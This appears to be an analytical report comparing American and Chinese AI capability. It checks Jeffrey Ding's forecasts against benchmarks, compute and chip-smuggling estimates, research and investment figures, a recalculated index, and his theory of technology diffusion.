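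Both explanations could be partly true, and they lead to different forecasts. If Chinese companies depend on American models' answers, American companies can lengthen the lag by blocking suspicious accounts, but blocking will make little difference if Chinese companies depend mainly on published research and their own skill. Ahmed forecasts a nine-month lag, assuming that the crackdown will matter. Tighter chip supplies could produce the same lag, so even an accurate forecast would not settle the dispute.

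### Testing the Oxford claims

The evidence is most relevant to Ding's 2019 statement that China was "not poised to overtake the U.S." American models still led the overall rankings described here in late 2026, although GLM-5.2 topped a global ranking for coding by AI agents in June. The results also strongly support Ding's 2018 claim about how quickly Chinese researchers could reproduce foreign advances, at least for language models. Chinese researchers took 14 months to pass GPT-4 and about six to match GPT-5.2.

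These results can't test Ding's estimate that China had half of America's capability, because he based it on inputs. Tests of language models also reveal little about facial recognition, self-driving cars or secret military systems. When a newspaper treats one LiveBench comparison as a measure of the gap between two countries' AI, it repeats the mistake Ding called the AI abstraction problem.

Ding's broader complaint that Americans overestimate China has a mixed record. In his own *Foreign Affairs* article, he underestimated how quickly Chinese companies would catch up. But the excitement over Kimi K3 fits the complaint well. Axios announced that China had "erased" the American lead, yet two months later eight other models had passed K3 or stayed ahead of it.

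## Chips, researchers, data and money since 2018

Ding built his 2018 estimate from inputs (chips, researchers, data and money), so it can't be updated with test scores. Newer figures show that Chinese researchers have closed much of the gap, but Chinese chip-makers remain far behind. Private investors now put 23 times as much money into American AI companies as into Chinese ones. Nobody has a good measure of the two countries' data.

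### Chips and compute

Ding wrote in 2018 that catching up in AI hardware "may take a long time, if it happens at all". Most of his evidence concerned chips in general. For example, Chinese factories produced less than 13% of the integrated circuits the country needed.

Researchers can now measure AI chips separately. They usually count compute in H100-equivalents, calculated by dividing a chip's peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. According to Stanford HAI, Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI compute. Google and Amazon supply much of the rest, and Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has a small but growing share.

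The gap is also wide when researchers count chips by where they are located. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. An earlier Epoch AI count of large computing clusters, from May 2025, gave the United States about three-quarters and China 15%.

The Chinese figures are uncertain. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the cluster data for China as a lower bound because they include only verified systems. Chinese industry figures, however, can be too high. According to a Leiphone article that ChinAI translated, some cloud providers that had split a computing project each reported all of its revenue as their own. Even so, no plausible correction would bring China near 72%.

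Huawei's output shows why. Epoch AI estimates the two companies' 2026 production as follows. The last row is the second row divided by the first.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Compute (H100-equivalents) | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Average compute per chip | 0.6 | 3.9 |

Nvidia makes about four times as many chips as Huawei, and each is nearly seven times as fast, so Huawei produces less than 4% as much compute. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites a lower estimate from the Institute for Progress that Huawei produces 1% to 2% as much compute as the United States.

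The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory that sit beside a processor and feed it data. Chinese factories make very little of it. In Epoch AI's model, about a third of Huawei's 2026 chips use foreign memory that the company stockpiled or smuggled, and half use a slower kind of memory. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030.

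Fedasiuk and Torres (2026), in *The Lithography Loophole*, are much more worried about Chinese production. They argue that China's several hundred older lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, can almost certainly make millions of high-end processor dies in 2026. A die is a single piece of silicon, and each of Huawei's leading chips contains two. Both estimates could be right, because the 1.5 million chips that Epoch AI estimates would need about three million dies, and dies are of little use without memory.

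Huawei's chips compare better with Nvidia's when price is taken into account. If Huawei's newest chip costs $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 costs $40,000, as Epoch AI assumes, the B300 does about 3.4 times as many calculations per dollar. But the two chips move data to and from memory at about the same rate per dollar, and that rate often limits how fast a chip can run a finished model. Huawei's disadvantage is therefore probably smaller for running models than for training them.

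Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for years. The food-delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether this is plausible.

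Ding's caution about hardware has held up well. Huawei's largest known AI data centre, at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, has the computing capacity of about 81,000 H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

### Export controls and smuggling

American policy is one reason the gap has lasted. The Commerce Department tightened its October 2022 restrictions on AI chips a year later. In April 2025 it required licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. Chinese customers had already imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s.

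Washington partly reversed course in January 2026, when it began to consider licences for the H200, a more powerful chip, case by case. The newsletter AI Central reports that Chinese customs officers were told that month to block H200 imports, and that Shanghai and other cities had begun requiring state-owned data centres to buy more than half their chips from Chinese suppliers. By July more Chinese buyers had licences, but Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, described deliveries as negligible.

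Sales briefly picked up. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October. In November, Nvidia's interim chief executive said the company had stopped shipping them but gave no reason.

Smugglers have made up part of the shortage. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI used two methods. It started with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and press investigations described as diverted or missing, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases, which gave a median of about 530,000. It also multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by the volume each one probably handled, which gave a median of about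 700,000.

The known smuggling cases equal about a quarter of the compute that China bought legally or made itself, which implies that legal and domestic compute totaled about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Adding the estimated 660,000 smuggled gives China nearly 1.9 million at the end of 2025, and smuggling accounts for 35% of that total. Across Epoch AI's range, the smuggled share would be between about 20% and 57%.

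Trade records also suggest large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. On 3 December 2026 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). But he did not tell the senators how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, a Singapore company at the centre of the investigation, according to McGuire (2026, *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*).

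The government had already changed the rules in November. Exporters now need licences to send AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Chinese companies had generally been free to rent chips abroad that they could not legally buy, but they may no longer rent large numbers of them.

The controls have probably reduced China's compute substantially, though nobody can observe how much it would have without them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100, so those chips would also provide more computing power than China's entire stock at the end of 2025. However, Chinese companies might not have been able to buy that many because of Beijing's own import restrictions.

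### Research and researchers

In 2018 Ding judged that Chinese AI research was high in quality but short on fundamental innovation. He thought Chinese academics and companies mostly applied existing technology, and asked whether they would adopt the "moonshot" thinking that produces new technology.

Citations have since moved strongly towards China. In 2019, Dai already reported in *China’s AI research quickly catching up to US in this new metric* that Chinese researchers were gaining on Americans in high-impact papers. Stanford HAI now ranks China first in number of AI papers, citations and patents granted. The number of Chinese papers among the 100 most-cited AI papers rose from 33 in 2021 to 41 in 2024. This is better evidence than a count of all papers, which a country can raise by publishing many papers that are rarely cited.

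A highly cited paper can describe a useful tool rather than a new idea. Epoch AI's list of notable models, which Stanford HAI uses, comes a little closer to measuring innovation, because a model can qualify by advancing the state of the art or for its historical importance. In 2023 the United States produced 61 of these models and China produced 15. In 2025 the United States produced 50 and China produced 30. People choose the models by hand and may miss some Chinese ones, and a model with authors in both countries counts for both.

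American patents also have more influence than Chinese ones. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) reports that Chinese applicants file fewer than 10% of their patents abroad. That share is still low, though it may be higher than the 4% Ding reported to Congress in 2019.

Some Chinese writers see the shortage of basic breakthroughs as a reasonable choice. An essay translated in Sinification's *China's AI Path and the Needham Question* argues that China need not prioritize "0 to 1" discoveries because it is better at scaling up applications. Ding's criticism is therefore weaker than it was in 2018 but still relevant.

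The United States still has more AI researchers and developers than any other country. According to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026), the number moving there from abroad has fallen 89% since 2017. It fell 80% in the last year alone, so a year earlier it must still have been about 55% of its 2017 level. About half of the decline is therefore very recent, and its effect on American research may take years to appear.

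China has long trained many of the people American laboratories hire. It already had more science and engineering graduates than any other country when Ding wrote, and MERICS lists a large talent pool among China's current strengths. China's position will improve if fewer of those graduates leave, even if its universities train no more of them. But lower migration to the United States does not show that they stayed in China, since some may have gone elsewhere.

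### Why phones were a poor measure of data

Ding's index put China ahead on only one driver, data, which he measured by the number of mobile users. That was defensible in 2018, when many commercial AI systems learned from what customers clicked, bought or watched.

Companies train language models mainly on text and computer code, much of it from the public web. Developers in Beijing and San Francisco can both collect web pages in English and Chinese. Data on people's phone messages and payments mostly stays inside the company that runs the app. Another hundred million phone users therefore give Chinese developers little usable data that American developers can't get.

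Having more data may also be less of an advantage than it was. Stanford HAI reports that leading researchers think developers have exhausted the supply of high-quality human text, and cites an Epoch AI projection that the supply could run out between 2026 and 2032. Text written by AI models can speed up training but has not fully replaced human text. Careful data selection also helps. OLMo 3.1 Think, an American model whose developers removed repeated and poor material from its training data, matches Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters.

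Ding later argued in a McKinsey Global Institute interview that data is always specific to an application, rejecting the idea of a single national stock of data. Having the most phone users, he said, doesn't help a country build self-driving cars. He also described a Chinese company that uses cameras to inspect knives in a factory. Such a system needs pictures of flawed blades, so even a very large set of shopping records would not help it.

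Since January 2024, Chinese companies have been able to record data as an asset in their accounts. A survey quoted by ChinAI found that 199 listed firms, 2% of the total, did so that year, valuing their data at a combined $309 million. That figure is a poor measure of what China's data is worth, because the big internet companies, which hold much of it, were reluctant to take part.

### Private investment

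Chinese start-ups received 48% of the world's funding for AI start-ups in 2017. In 2025, Chinese companies received 3.6% of the world's private AI investment, or $12.4 billion (The Next Web, 2026) out of $344.7 billion (Tech Jacks Solutions, *Stanford AI Index 2026*). The total for the United States was $285.9 billion (The Next Web, 2026). All three dollar figures come from Stanford's AI Index.

The 48% figure was a peak that followed a sudden one-year jump, and Ding warned that speculative investment could lead to boom and bust. Castro and McLaughlin's figures show that Chinese firms were already falling behind in 2019, well before the 2022 chip controls or the excitement over ChatGPT, so neither can have started the decline.

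Since then, the gap has widened mainly because investment in America has grown. Private investment in Chinese AI rose 60% between 2023 and 2025, while American investment more than quadrupled. Companies in California alone received $218 billion in 2025. Stanford HAI reports that generative AI, which produces text, pictures and code, received nearly half of all private AI funding that year.

American companies also have much more revenue to show investors. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

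Private investment figures understate Chinese spending because they leave out government funds. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment* reports that government guidance funds put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. Even if all of that had been spent in the last eight years of the period, it would average $23 billion a year. Adding that to China's 2025 total would still leave the United States with eight times as much. The private figures also leave out what large companies such as Alibaba and Google spend from their own revenue.

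The gap in new companies is similar. In 2024 investors funded 1,073 new AI companies in the United States and 98 in China, out of 2,049 worldwide, according to AI Index figures that MUFG reproduces. The American number rose to 1,953 in 2025, more than ten times any other country's.

### Recalculating the index

These figures make it possible to update the AIPI. The update is this report's own calculation, which uses Ding's method but replaces every proxy except the one for data.

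| Driver | Ding's proxies | Replacement | Source | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Chip sales; FPGA financing | AI compute added since 2022, by location | Epoch AI | 10% | 72% |
| Data | Mobile users | None; 2016 figures kept | Ding | 20.0% | 5.5% |
| Research and algorithms | AI experts; AAAI presentations | Notable AI models, 2025 (95 worldwide) | Stanford HAI | 31.6% | 52.6% |
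| Commercial AI sector | Number of AI companies | Newly funded AI companies, 2024 | MUFG | 4.8% | 52.4% |
| Commercial AI sector | Investment, 2012–2016; start-up funding, 2017 | Private AI investment, 2025 | The Next Web; Tech Jacks Solutions | 3.6% | 82.9% |

Private investment replaces two of Ding's proxies, so it counts twice. The commercial driver is then 4.0 for China and 72.8 for the United States, and the scores are:

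China: (10 + 20 + 31.6 + 4.0) / 4 = 16.4

United States: (72 + 5.5 + 52.6 + 72.8) / 4 = 50.7

China's score is now 0.32 times America's, down from 0.53 in 2018. China's score has barely changed from 17.1, while America's has risen from 32.5. The two countries now account for 67 of the 100 points, which is more plausible than the 50 in Ding's version.

Some of the change comes from the new proxies. Updating only the funding figures is the best way to separate out that part, because those figures measure nearly the same thing in both periods.

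| Version | China | United States | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding's index (2018) | 17.1 | 32.5 | 0.53 |
| Update funding only | 13.2 | 39.6 | 0.33 |
| Update everything except funding | 20.3 | 43.7 | 0.47 |
| Update everything | 16.4 | 50.7 | 0.32 |
| Update everything and add $23 billion of state funding | 17.4 | 49.9 | 0.35 |
| Update everything and leave out data | 15.2 | 65.8 | 0.23 |

Funding accounts for 70% to 95% of the fall in the ratio, depending on whether one updates the funding figure last or first. Most of the fall therefore comes from a real change in where investors put their money, though the figures for the two periods come from different firms and 2017 was an unusually good year for China.

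The other replacement measures reflect both real changes and changes in definition. Ding's chip figure counted sales by American companies, so an Nvidia chip in Shanghai added to the American score, whereas the new figure counts it for China. Counting only new companies with funding, rather than all AI companies, probably lowers China's score. In research, the number of notable models favours China more than Ding's proxies did, and using China's 41% share of the most-cited papers instead would add another 2.4 points to its score.

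The data row is the hardest to defend. Phones contribute 5 of China's 16.4 points, and without them China would score less than a quarter as much as the United States.

### How Chinese models came close

In March 2026, the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% on Stanford HAI's measure. This small performance gap and an input ratio of 0.32 can both be correct, but the difference between them needs explaining.

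China is further behind America in compute than in AI models, and the difference needs explaining. The world's AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling about every seven months, and America has 7.2 times as much as China. If both countries' compute grows at the world rate, China is 7 × log₂(7.2), or about 20 months, behind. Its best models have recently trailed America's by only about four to eight months.

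Part of the answer is that a company can train a model without a whole country's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* argues that the leading developers use only a minority of the world's AI compute. Much of the rest serves customers or runs other kinds of AI. At the end of 2025 the American company xAI, one of the leading developers, had roughly 660,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of China's total. China therefore had enough chips for a few strong laboratories, although it would have had to concentrate them. The same applies to money, since much American investment pays for data centres that serve users rather than for improving the next model.

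Chinese developers also had more compute than the chips inside China provided, because they could rent machines abroad. If that access mattered a lot, the November 2026 rules should slow them down.

As followers, Chinese laboratories can also skip many failed experiments. MERICS points to China's close ties to open-source communities, which quickly spread knowledge of what works. Chinese models have regularly matched American ones some months later, which fits both this explanation and the American accusation of distillation, so the timing alone can't show which matters more.

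Many people also credit the chip shortage for the efficiency of Chinese models. In *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, Hugging Face links the shortage to Chinese developers' work on models that need less compute. The low prices of Chinese models are consistent with this, but companies can also cut prices to win customers. The shortage gives developers a reason to make models efficient, but they also need skilled researchers to do it. China's relative strength in research probably explains the efficiency better than the shortage does.

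These advantages may not last. Epoch AI expects OpenAI and Anthropic to keep increasing their compute faster than the world's total grows, and to use a much larger share of it within a few years. To keep pace, a Chinese laboratory would then need a large part of China's chips, and would have to compete for them with every other Chinese company that wanted to train or run AI.

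## Adoption across the economy and the lessons of earlier technologies

In his 2019 testimony, Ding conceded that China might be faster than the United States at diffusion, or spreading inventions through its economy. By 2023 he had studied the question and concluded that China was slower, and this had become his main reason for expecting the American lead to last.

Ding made this argument in a journal article, *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (Ding, 2024), published online in 2023, and in a book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). In his February 2023 testimony, *China’s Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies* (Ding, 2023), he told the USCC that "innovation" appeared 146 times in its latest annual report and "diffusion" twice.

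### The argument step by step

Ding's argument has four premises:

1. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, shifts economic power when a country uses it across most of its industries. Inventing it matters much less.
2. This takes decades, because firms have to reorganise their work around the technology.
3. The speed depends on how many people have adequate engineering skills, more than on how brilliant the top experts are.
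4. China is short of such skills, and its firms have been slow to adopt earlier digital technologies.

Ding concludes that the United States should gain more from AI than China does, even if Chinese laboratories do excellent research.

The first premise contradicts an older theory that a country rises by dominating a new "leading sector" such as chemicals. Germany had the top chemists in the late nineteenth century, but the United States pulled ahead by spreading machine tools and basic chemical processes through many industries. Ding also cites an estimate that 93% of productivity growth in rich countries came from knowledge that originated abroad. That average probably applies less to the United States, which invents more of what it uses than a small country can.

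The skill in Ding's third premise is fairly modest. In an interview with the bank UBS, he described a developer who can take an open-source model, train it further on one industry's data and show how a company might use it. He wants to know how many such people a country has. He calls the schools and training that produce them "skill infrastructure". Examples range from night lectures for British mechanics in the past to computer science degrees.

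Ding limits the argument to long-run economic growth. He told the USCC that it applied less to military power, prestige or control of supply chains, where being first may matter more.

### Japan and the computer

Ding thinks the closest parallel to today is the contest over computers between the United States and Japan. Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s, and many Americans expected Japan to overtake the United States. But computers spread more widely through the American economy, including its service industries, and American productivity boomed in the 1990s. Ding credits America's larger supply of software engineers. Many of them came from abroad, while Japan relied mostly on its own engineers.

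The productivity gains from computers were slow to appear. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The gains showed up in the statistics a few years later, so it would have been a mistake to dismiss computers based on the figures available when he wrote.

The political scientist David Kang offers a simpler explanation in a set of reviews of the book, *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025). Japan had far fewer people than the United States, so it was never likely to have the larger economy. Kang also blames Japan's failure to reform, and notes that its economy grew by only 0.97% a year from 1990 to 2019.

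Ding replied that Japan's challenge was real, because in the early 1990s its GDP per person peaked at about 85% of America's and its total GDP at 71%. Those two figures are inconsistent, since Ding puts Japan's population at about half of America's, and 85% of American GDP per person would then make Japan's economy only about 43% as large. The 71% probably reflects the very high value of the yen at the time. Kang is therefore right that Japan was far from having the larger economy, but population can't explain why Japan also stopped catching up in output per person. Slow adoption of computers might explain it, as might the lack of reform, which could itself have slowed adoption.

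Other reviewers doubted that the theory can predict anything. Daniel Drezner objected that people can recognise a general-purpose technology only in hindsight. Ding pointed to a method that counts how many different fields mention a technology in their patents. The objection is already weak for AI because so many industries use the technology. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen made the more damaging point that Ding doesn't specify in advance what good skill infrastructure looks like. Without a definition, it is hard to tell whether China's hundreds of new AI courses are the modern equivalent of the mechanics' lectures or a waste of money.

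### The evidence for a deficit

To measure the deficit, Ding used the 2020 Global Innovation Index, a United Nations agency's ranking of countries, and sorted some of its indicators into two groups. One group measured innovation, for example by the quality of a country's top three universities, and the other measured diffusion, for example by the links between businesses and universities.

| Average world rank | China | United States |
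|---|---|---|
| Innovation | 13.8 | 11.9 |
| Diffusion | 47.2 | 26.9 |

China ranked almost level with the United States on innovation but 20 places behind it on diffusion. The United States ranked 15 places lower on diffusion than on innovation, so by this measure it has a diffusion deficit too, though China's is more than twice as large.

The cloud comparison is easier to interpret. Companies that use cloud computing rent storage and processing over the internet instead of running their own machines. In his Senate testimony, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (Ding, 2023), Ding reported that American firms' cloud adoption rate averaged over 85% in 2018, more than double that of Chinese firms. In May 2026 he still put China's rate at half of America's. A firm that keeps its records in the cloud can connect an AI model to them quickly, while one with scattered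 or paper records has to digitise them first. MiningLamp's staff had described much the same problem with Chinese clients' old computer systems.

Cloud use is a sign of readiness for AI, though, and a firm can be ready for AI without using it much. Some Chinese firms may also run open-weight models on their own machines, which would not be counted in cloud figures.

Ding's evidence on skills is weaker. He counted universities where a researcher had published at least one paper at a leading AI conference in 2020 or 2021, and found 159 in the United States and 29 in China. Although this threshold is low, it measures research, and a college can train competent engineers without anyone on its staff publishing at such a conference. China's education ministry had approved an AI degree only in 2018, so most of the degree's graduates had yet to start work, and Ding thought it was too early to judge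 the reforms.

He has since become more worried about American policy. He told UBS that the United States had "a much larger margin to fail". But he also said that restrictions on foreign students and cuts to higher education were eroding the advantage that had helped it beat Japan.

### What surveys of firms and workers show

CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* compares three studies of AI use and finds that they contradict one another.

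| Published | Study | Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | SAS and Coleman Parkes | Organisations using generative AI | 83% | 65% |
| March 2025 | McKinsey | AI use among those surveyed | 56% (Greater China) | 57% (North America) |
| November 2025 | Microsoft | Working-age people using AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |

About the same share of McKinsey's respondents used AI regularly at work in Greater China and North America. McKinsey found that 25% in Greater China used it for work and 31% used it both for work and personally, compared with 15% and 42% in North America. The two groups add up to exactly 56% in Greater China and 57% in North America, so the first group apparently used AI only for work.

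Ding gives surveys like these almost no weight, because companies interpret "using AI" differently and exaggerate. American figures support him. SAS and Coleman Parkes found that 65% of American organisations were using generative AI in 2024. More than two years later, Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) showed only a quarter of American businesses using any AI, though the surveys probably covered very different kinds of firms.

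He would rather look at job advertisements for AI engineers and at how many tokens organisations pay for. Microsoft's institute has worked on measuring token use by country, so its estimate may be the best of the three for his purposes. It puts the United States ahead by 1.7 to one, but it may be too low for China, where Microsoft sees less of the market. CSIS also calculates that China has more users in total, about 150 million to America's 58 million. A large number of users helps companies improve their products, but the share of people using AI is a better measure of how far it has changed the economy.

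Many Chinese people are keen to try AI. Fortune (2026) carried an Associated Press report on crowds in Beijing and Shenzhen who queued for help installing OpenClaw, an AI agent. One of them, a 41-year-old human resources manager, was worried about falling behind. But these ordinary users needed engineers to get the software working, which is the bottleneck Ding describes.

### Robots

Ding's account is weakest on factories. In 2023 he listed industrial robots among the technologies that Chinese businesses had been slow to adopt, citing Chinese reports from 2019 and 2020. By 2024 China had 2,027,200 robots operating in factories, compared with 393,700 in the United States, according to CSIS.

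Much of that five-to-one lead comes from China's size. Based on the working-age populations implied by CSIS's figures, there were about 2.1 robots per thousand working-age people in China and 1.8 in the United States. But the Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* reports that China has also passed Germany and Japan in robot density, the usual measure of robots relative to factory workers. It argues that China's real advantage is its proven ability to deploy new technology quickly and at scale. As another example, it cites China's ports, which have 18 fully automated terminals open and 27 under construction.

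Most factory robots don't need advanced AI, and many just repeat the same programmed movement. Still, Chinese manufacturers have learned to install and maintain complicated machines in large numbers. In Ding's theory, that kind of widespread practical skill matters most. He may therefore be right about offices and small businesses but wrong about manufacturing, which is a much larger part of China's economy than of America's.

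### Efficiency, adoption and physical uses

In his testimony to Congress, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026), Kyle Chan of Brookings said that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for AGI. He said they and Chinese companies care more about efficient models, wide adoption and AI in the physical world.

Chinese developers use several techniques to make models cheaper to run. A "mixture of experts" model uses only some of its parameters for each token. Quantization stores each parameter less precisely, and going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the memory needed by three-quarters, usually with some loss of quality. American companies use the same techniques, but Chan says they are more central to Chinese research. Cheap models should help small firms adopt AI, but other obstacles remain. Ding told UBS that Chinese companies are still less willing than American ones to pay for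 AI subscriptions.

For physical uses of AI, China can draw on its suppliers of batteries, sensors and electric cars. Carmakers are trying out humanoid robots on assembly lines. The robot maker Unitree said it built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, a tiny number compared with two million ordinary factory robots. Chan considers American companies the leaders in the AI models that control robots, but doubts that they can match China's scale of production.

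The Chinese government's main programme for adoption is the AI+ Initiative, which aims to bring AI into manufacturing, health care, scientific research, education and public services. In guidelines of August 2025, the State Council set a target of more than 70% use of AI devices and agents by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. These percentages are hard to check because the guidelines don't define them. If they refer to people who use AI, Microsoft's figure of 15.4% three months later suggests that China was far from reaching them. If owning a phone with a built-in assistant counts, China could reach 70% without much change in how anyone works. As with the targets for the size of the AI industry, whether officials can later announce success may depend mostly on the definition they use.

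Schmidt and Selina Xu now argue that American companies are distracted by AGI while China concentrates on near-term uses. CSIS is not convinced that emphasizing adoption has put China ahead in it. It also points out that some American adoption depends on Chinese models, such as Alibaba's Qwen, which partly powers Airbnb's customer service. That example supports Ding's first premise, because Airbnb benefits from a model that Alibaba paid to develop.

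### The dispute of May 2026

Anthropic's paper *2028*, published on 14 May 2026, assumes a much faster timetable than Ding's. Anthropic expected "transformative AI" to arrive by 2028. It argued that if the American government acted now to tighten chip controls and stop distillation, the United States might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months.

Anthropic supported this with two claims about speed. It wrote that when a model gains a new military ability, such as coordinating a swarm of drones, a government can field it "in weeks, not years". It also argued that AI increasingly helps to build the next AI. On this argument, a country with more compute can run more experiments, find better algorithms and use the resulting models to improve the next ones, so an early lead grows. Anthropic warned that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster, but it ranked the quality of the models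 first.

Replying in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Ding noted that in January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything in 2026 or 2027. Ding joked that such AI is always two years away. He said his book had found that more than ten general-purpose technologies spread slowly. Electricity took decades to change armies, and did so mainly through communications, transport and logistics. Ding expects AI to follow a similar path and to have its main effect on national power perhaps ten or more years from now.

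The case for export controls depends partly on how soon AI will matter. Controls slow Chinese laboratories now but also push China to build its own chip industry. Someone who thinks the next two years will decide everything can accept that drawback. If AI takes a decade or more to matter, China will have time to benefit from that industry.

Ding conceded that AI could differ from earlier technologies if it speeds up its own development. But he pointed to an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand. They had to redesign their jobs around supervising AI agents, and for a time they spent every Friday cleaning up bad code. Ding argued that if three specialists needed that much adjustment, a whole economy or army will need far more.

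A reader who admired the book commented that Ding had still not taken rapid self-improvement seriously. In their review, Wei and Solingen had raised the related possibility that AI might drive its own diffusion. Electricity spread slowly partly because firms had to find and train people who understood it, whereas an AI agent can do some of the engineering needed to install AI. If agents become good enough, a shortage of engineers will stop mattering, and the country with the best models and the most chips will also have the most engineering labour. That would undermine Ding's third premise, and with it much of his case against China. The OpenAI experiment can even support this view, since the team reorganised itself in far less than a decade.

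### What has happened since

AI's abilities have improved faster than Ding's joke implied. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. About 10,000 of its agents had found the solution in 88 hours (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*, 2026). AI also does some AI research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents at Anthropic found better ways to reduce faults in small models, such as deception, than 28 experienced researchers had proposed. But those faults were easy to measure, and models are still poor at judging which research ideas are worth pursuing.

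Ordinary businesses have changed much more slowly. The share of American firms using AI, a quarter according to the Census Bureau, is rising only gradually. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%. American output per hour grew by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter, near the bottom of its recent range, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Ding's theory predicts such slow change in the early years of a general-purpose technology, but these figures are also consistent with AI being less useful to firms than its promoters think.

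In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, however, Benjamin Todd (2026) counts $100 billion of combined annualised revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic by July, more than forecasters had expected by the end of the year. Ding can't easily dismiss this, since he prefers to look at what organisations pay for. The firms that already use AI seem to be using far more of it, while most others have barely started.

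Adoption has come closest to Anthropic's timetable in computer security. Anthropic reported that Firefox's developers, with access to Mythos Preview, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Attackers have also adopted AI quickly. In November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" since September in attacks using AI tools, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). In both cases a small group could use a model on software without retraining a large staff or rebuilding anything physical.

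Unlike finding software flaws, most military uses of AI require much more than the AI itself. An army that wants to coordinate drones with AI also needs the drones, secure communications, trained operators and commanders who trust the system. Anthropic's "weeks" may therefore be realistic for finding software flaws but far too short for drone swarms. Ding's decades may be too long for either if AI keeps taking over the engineering work that used to slow adoption.
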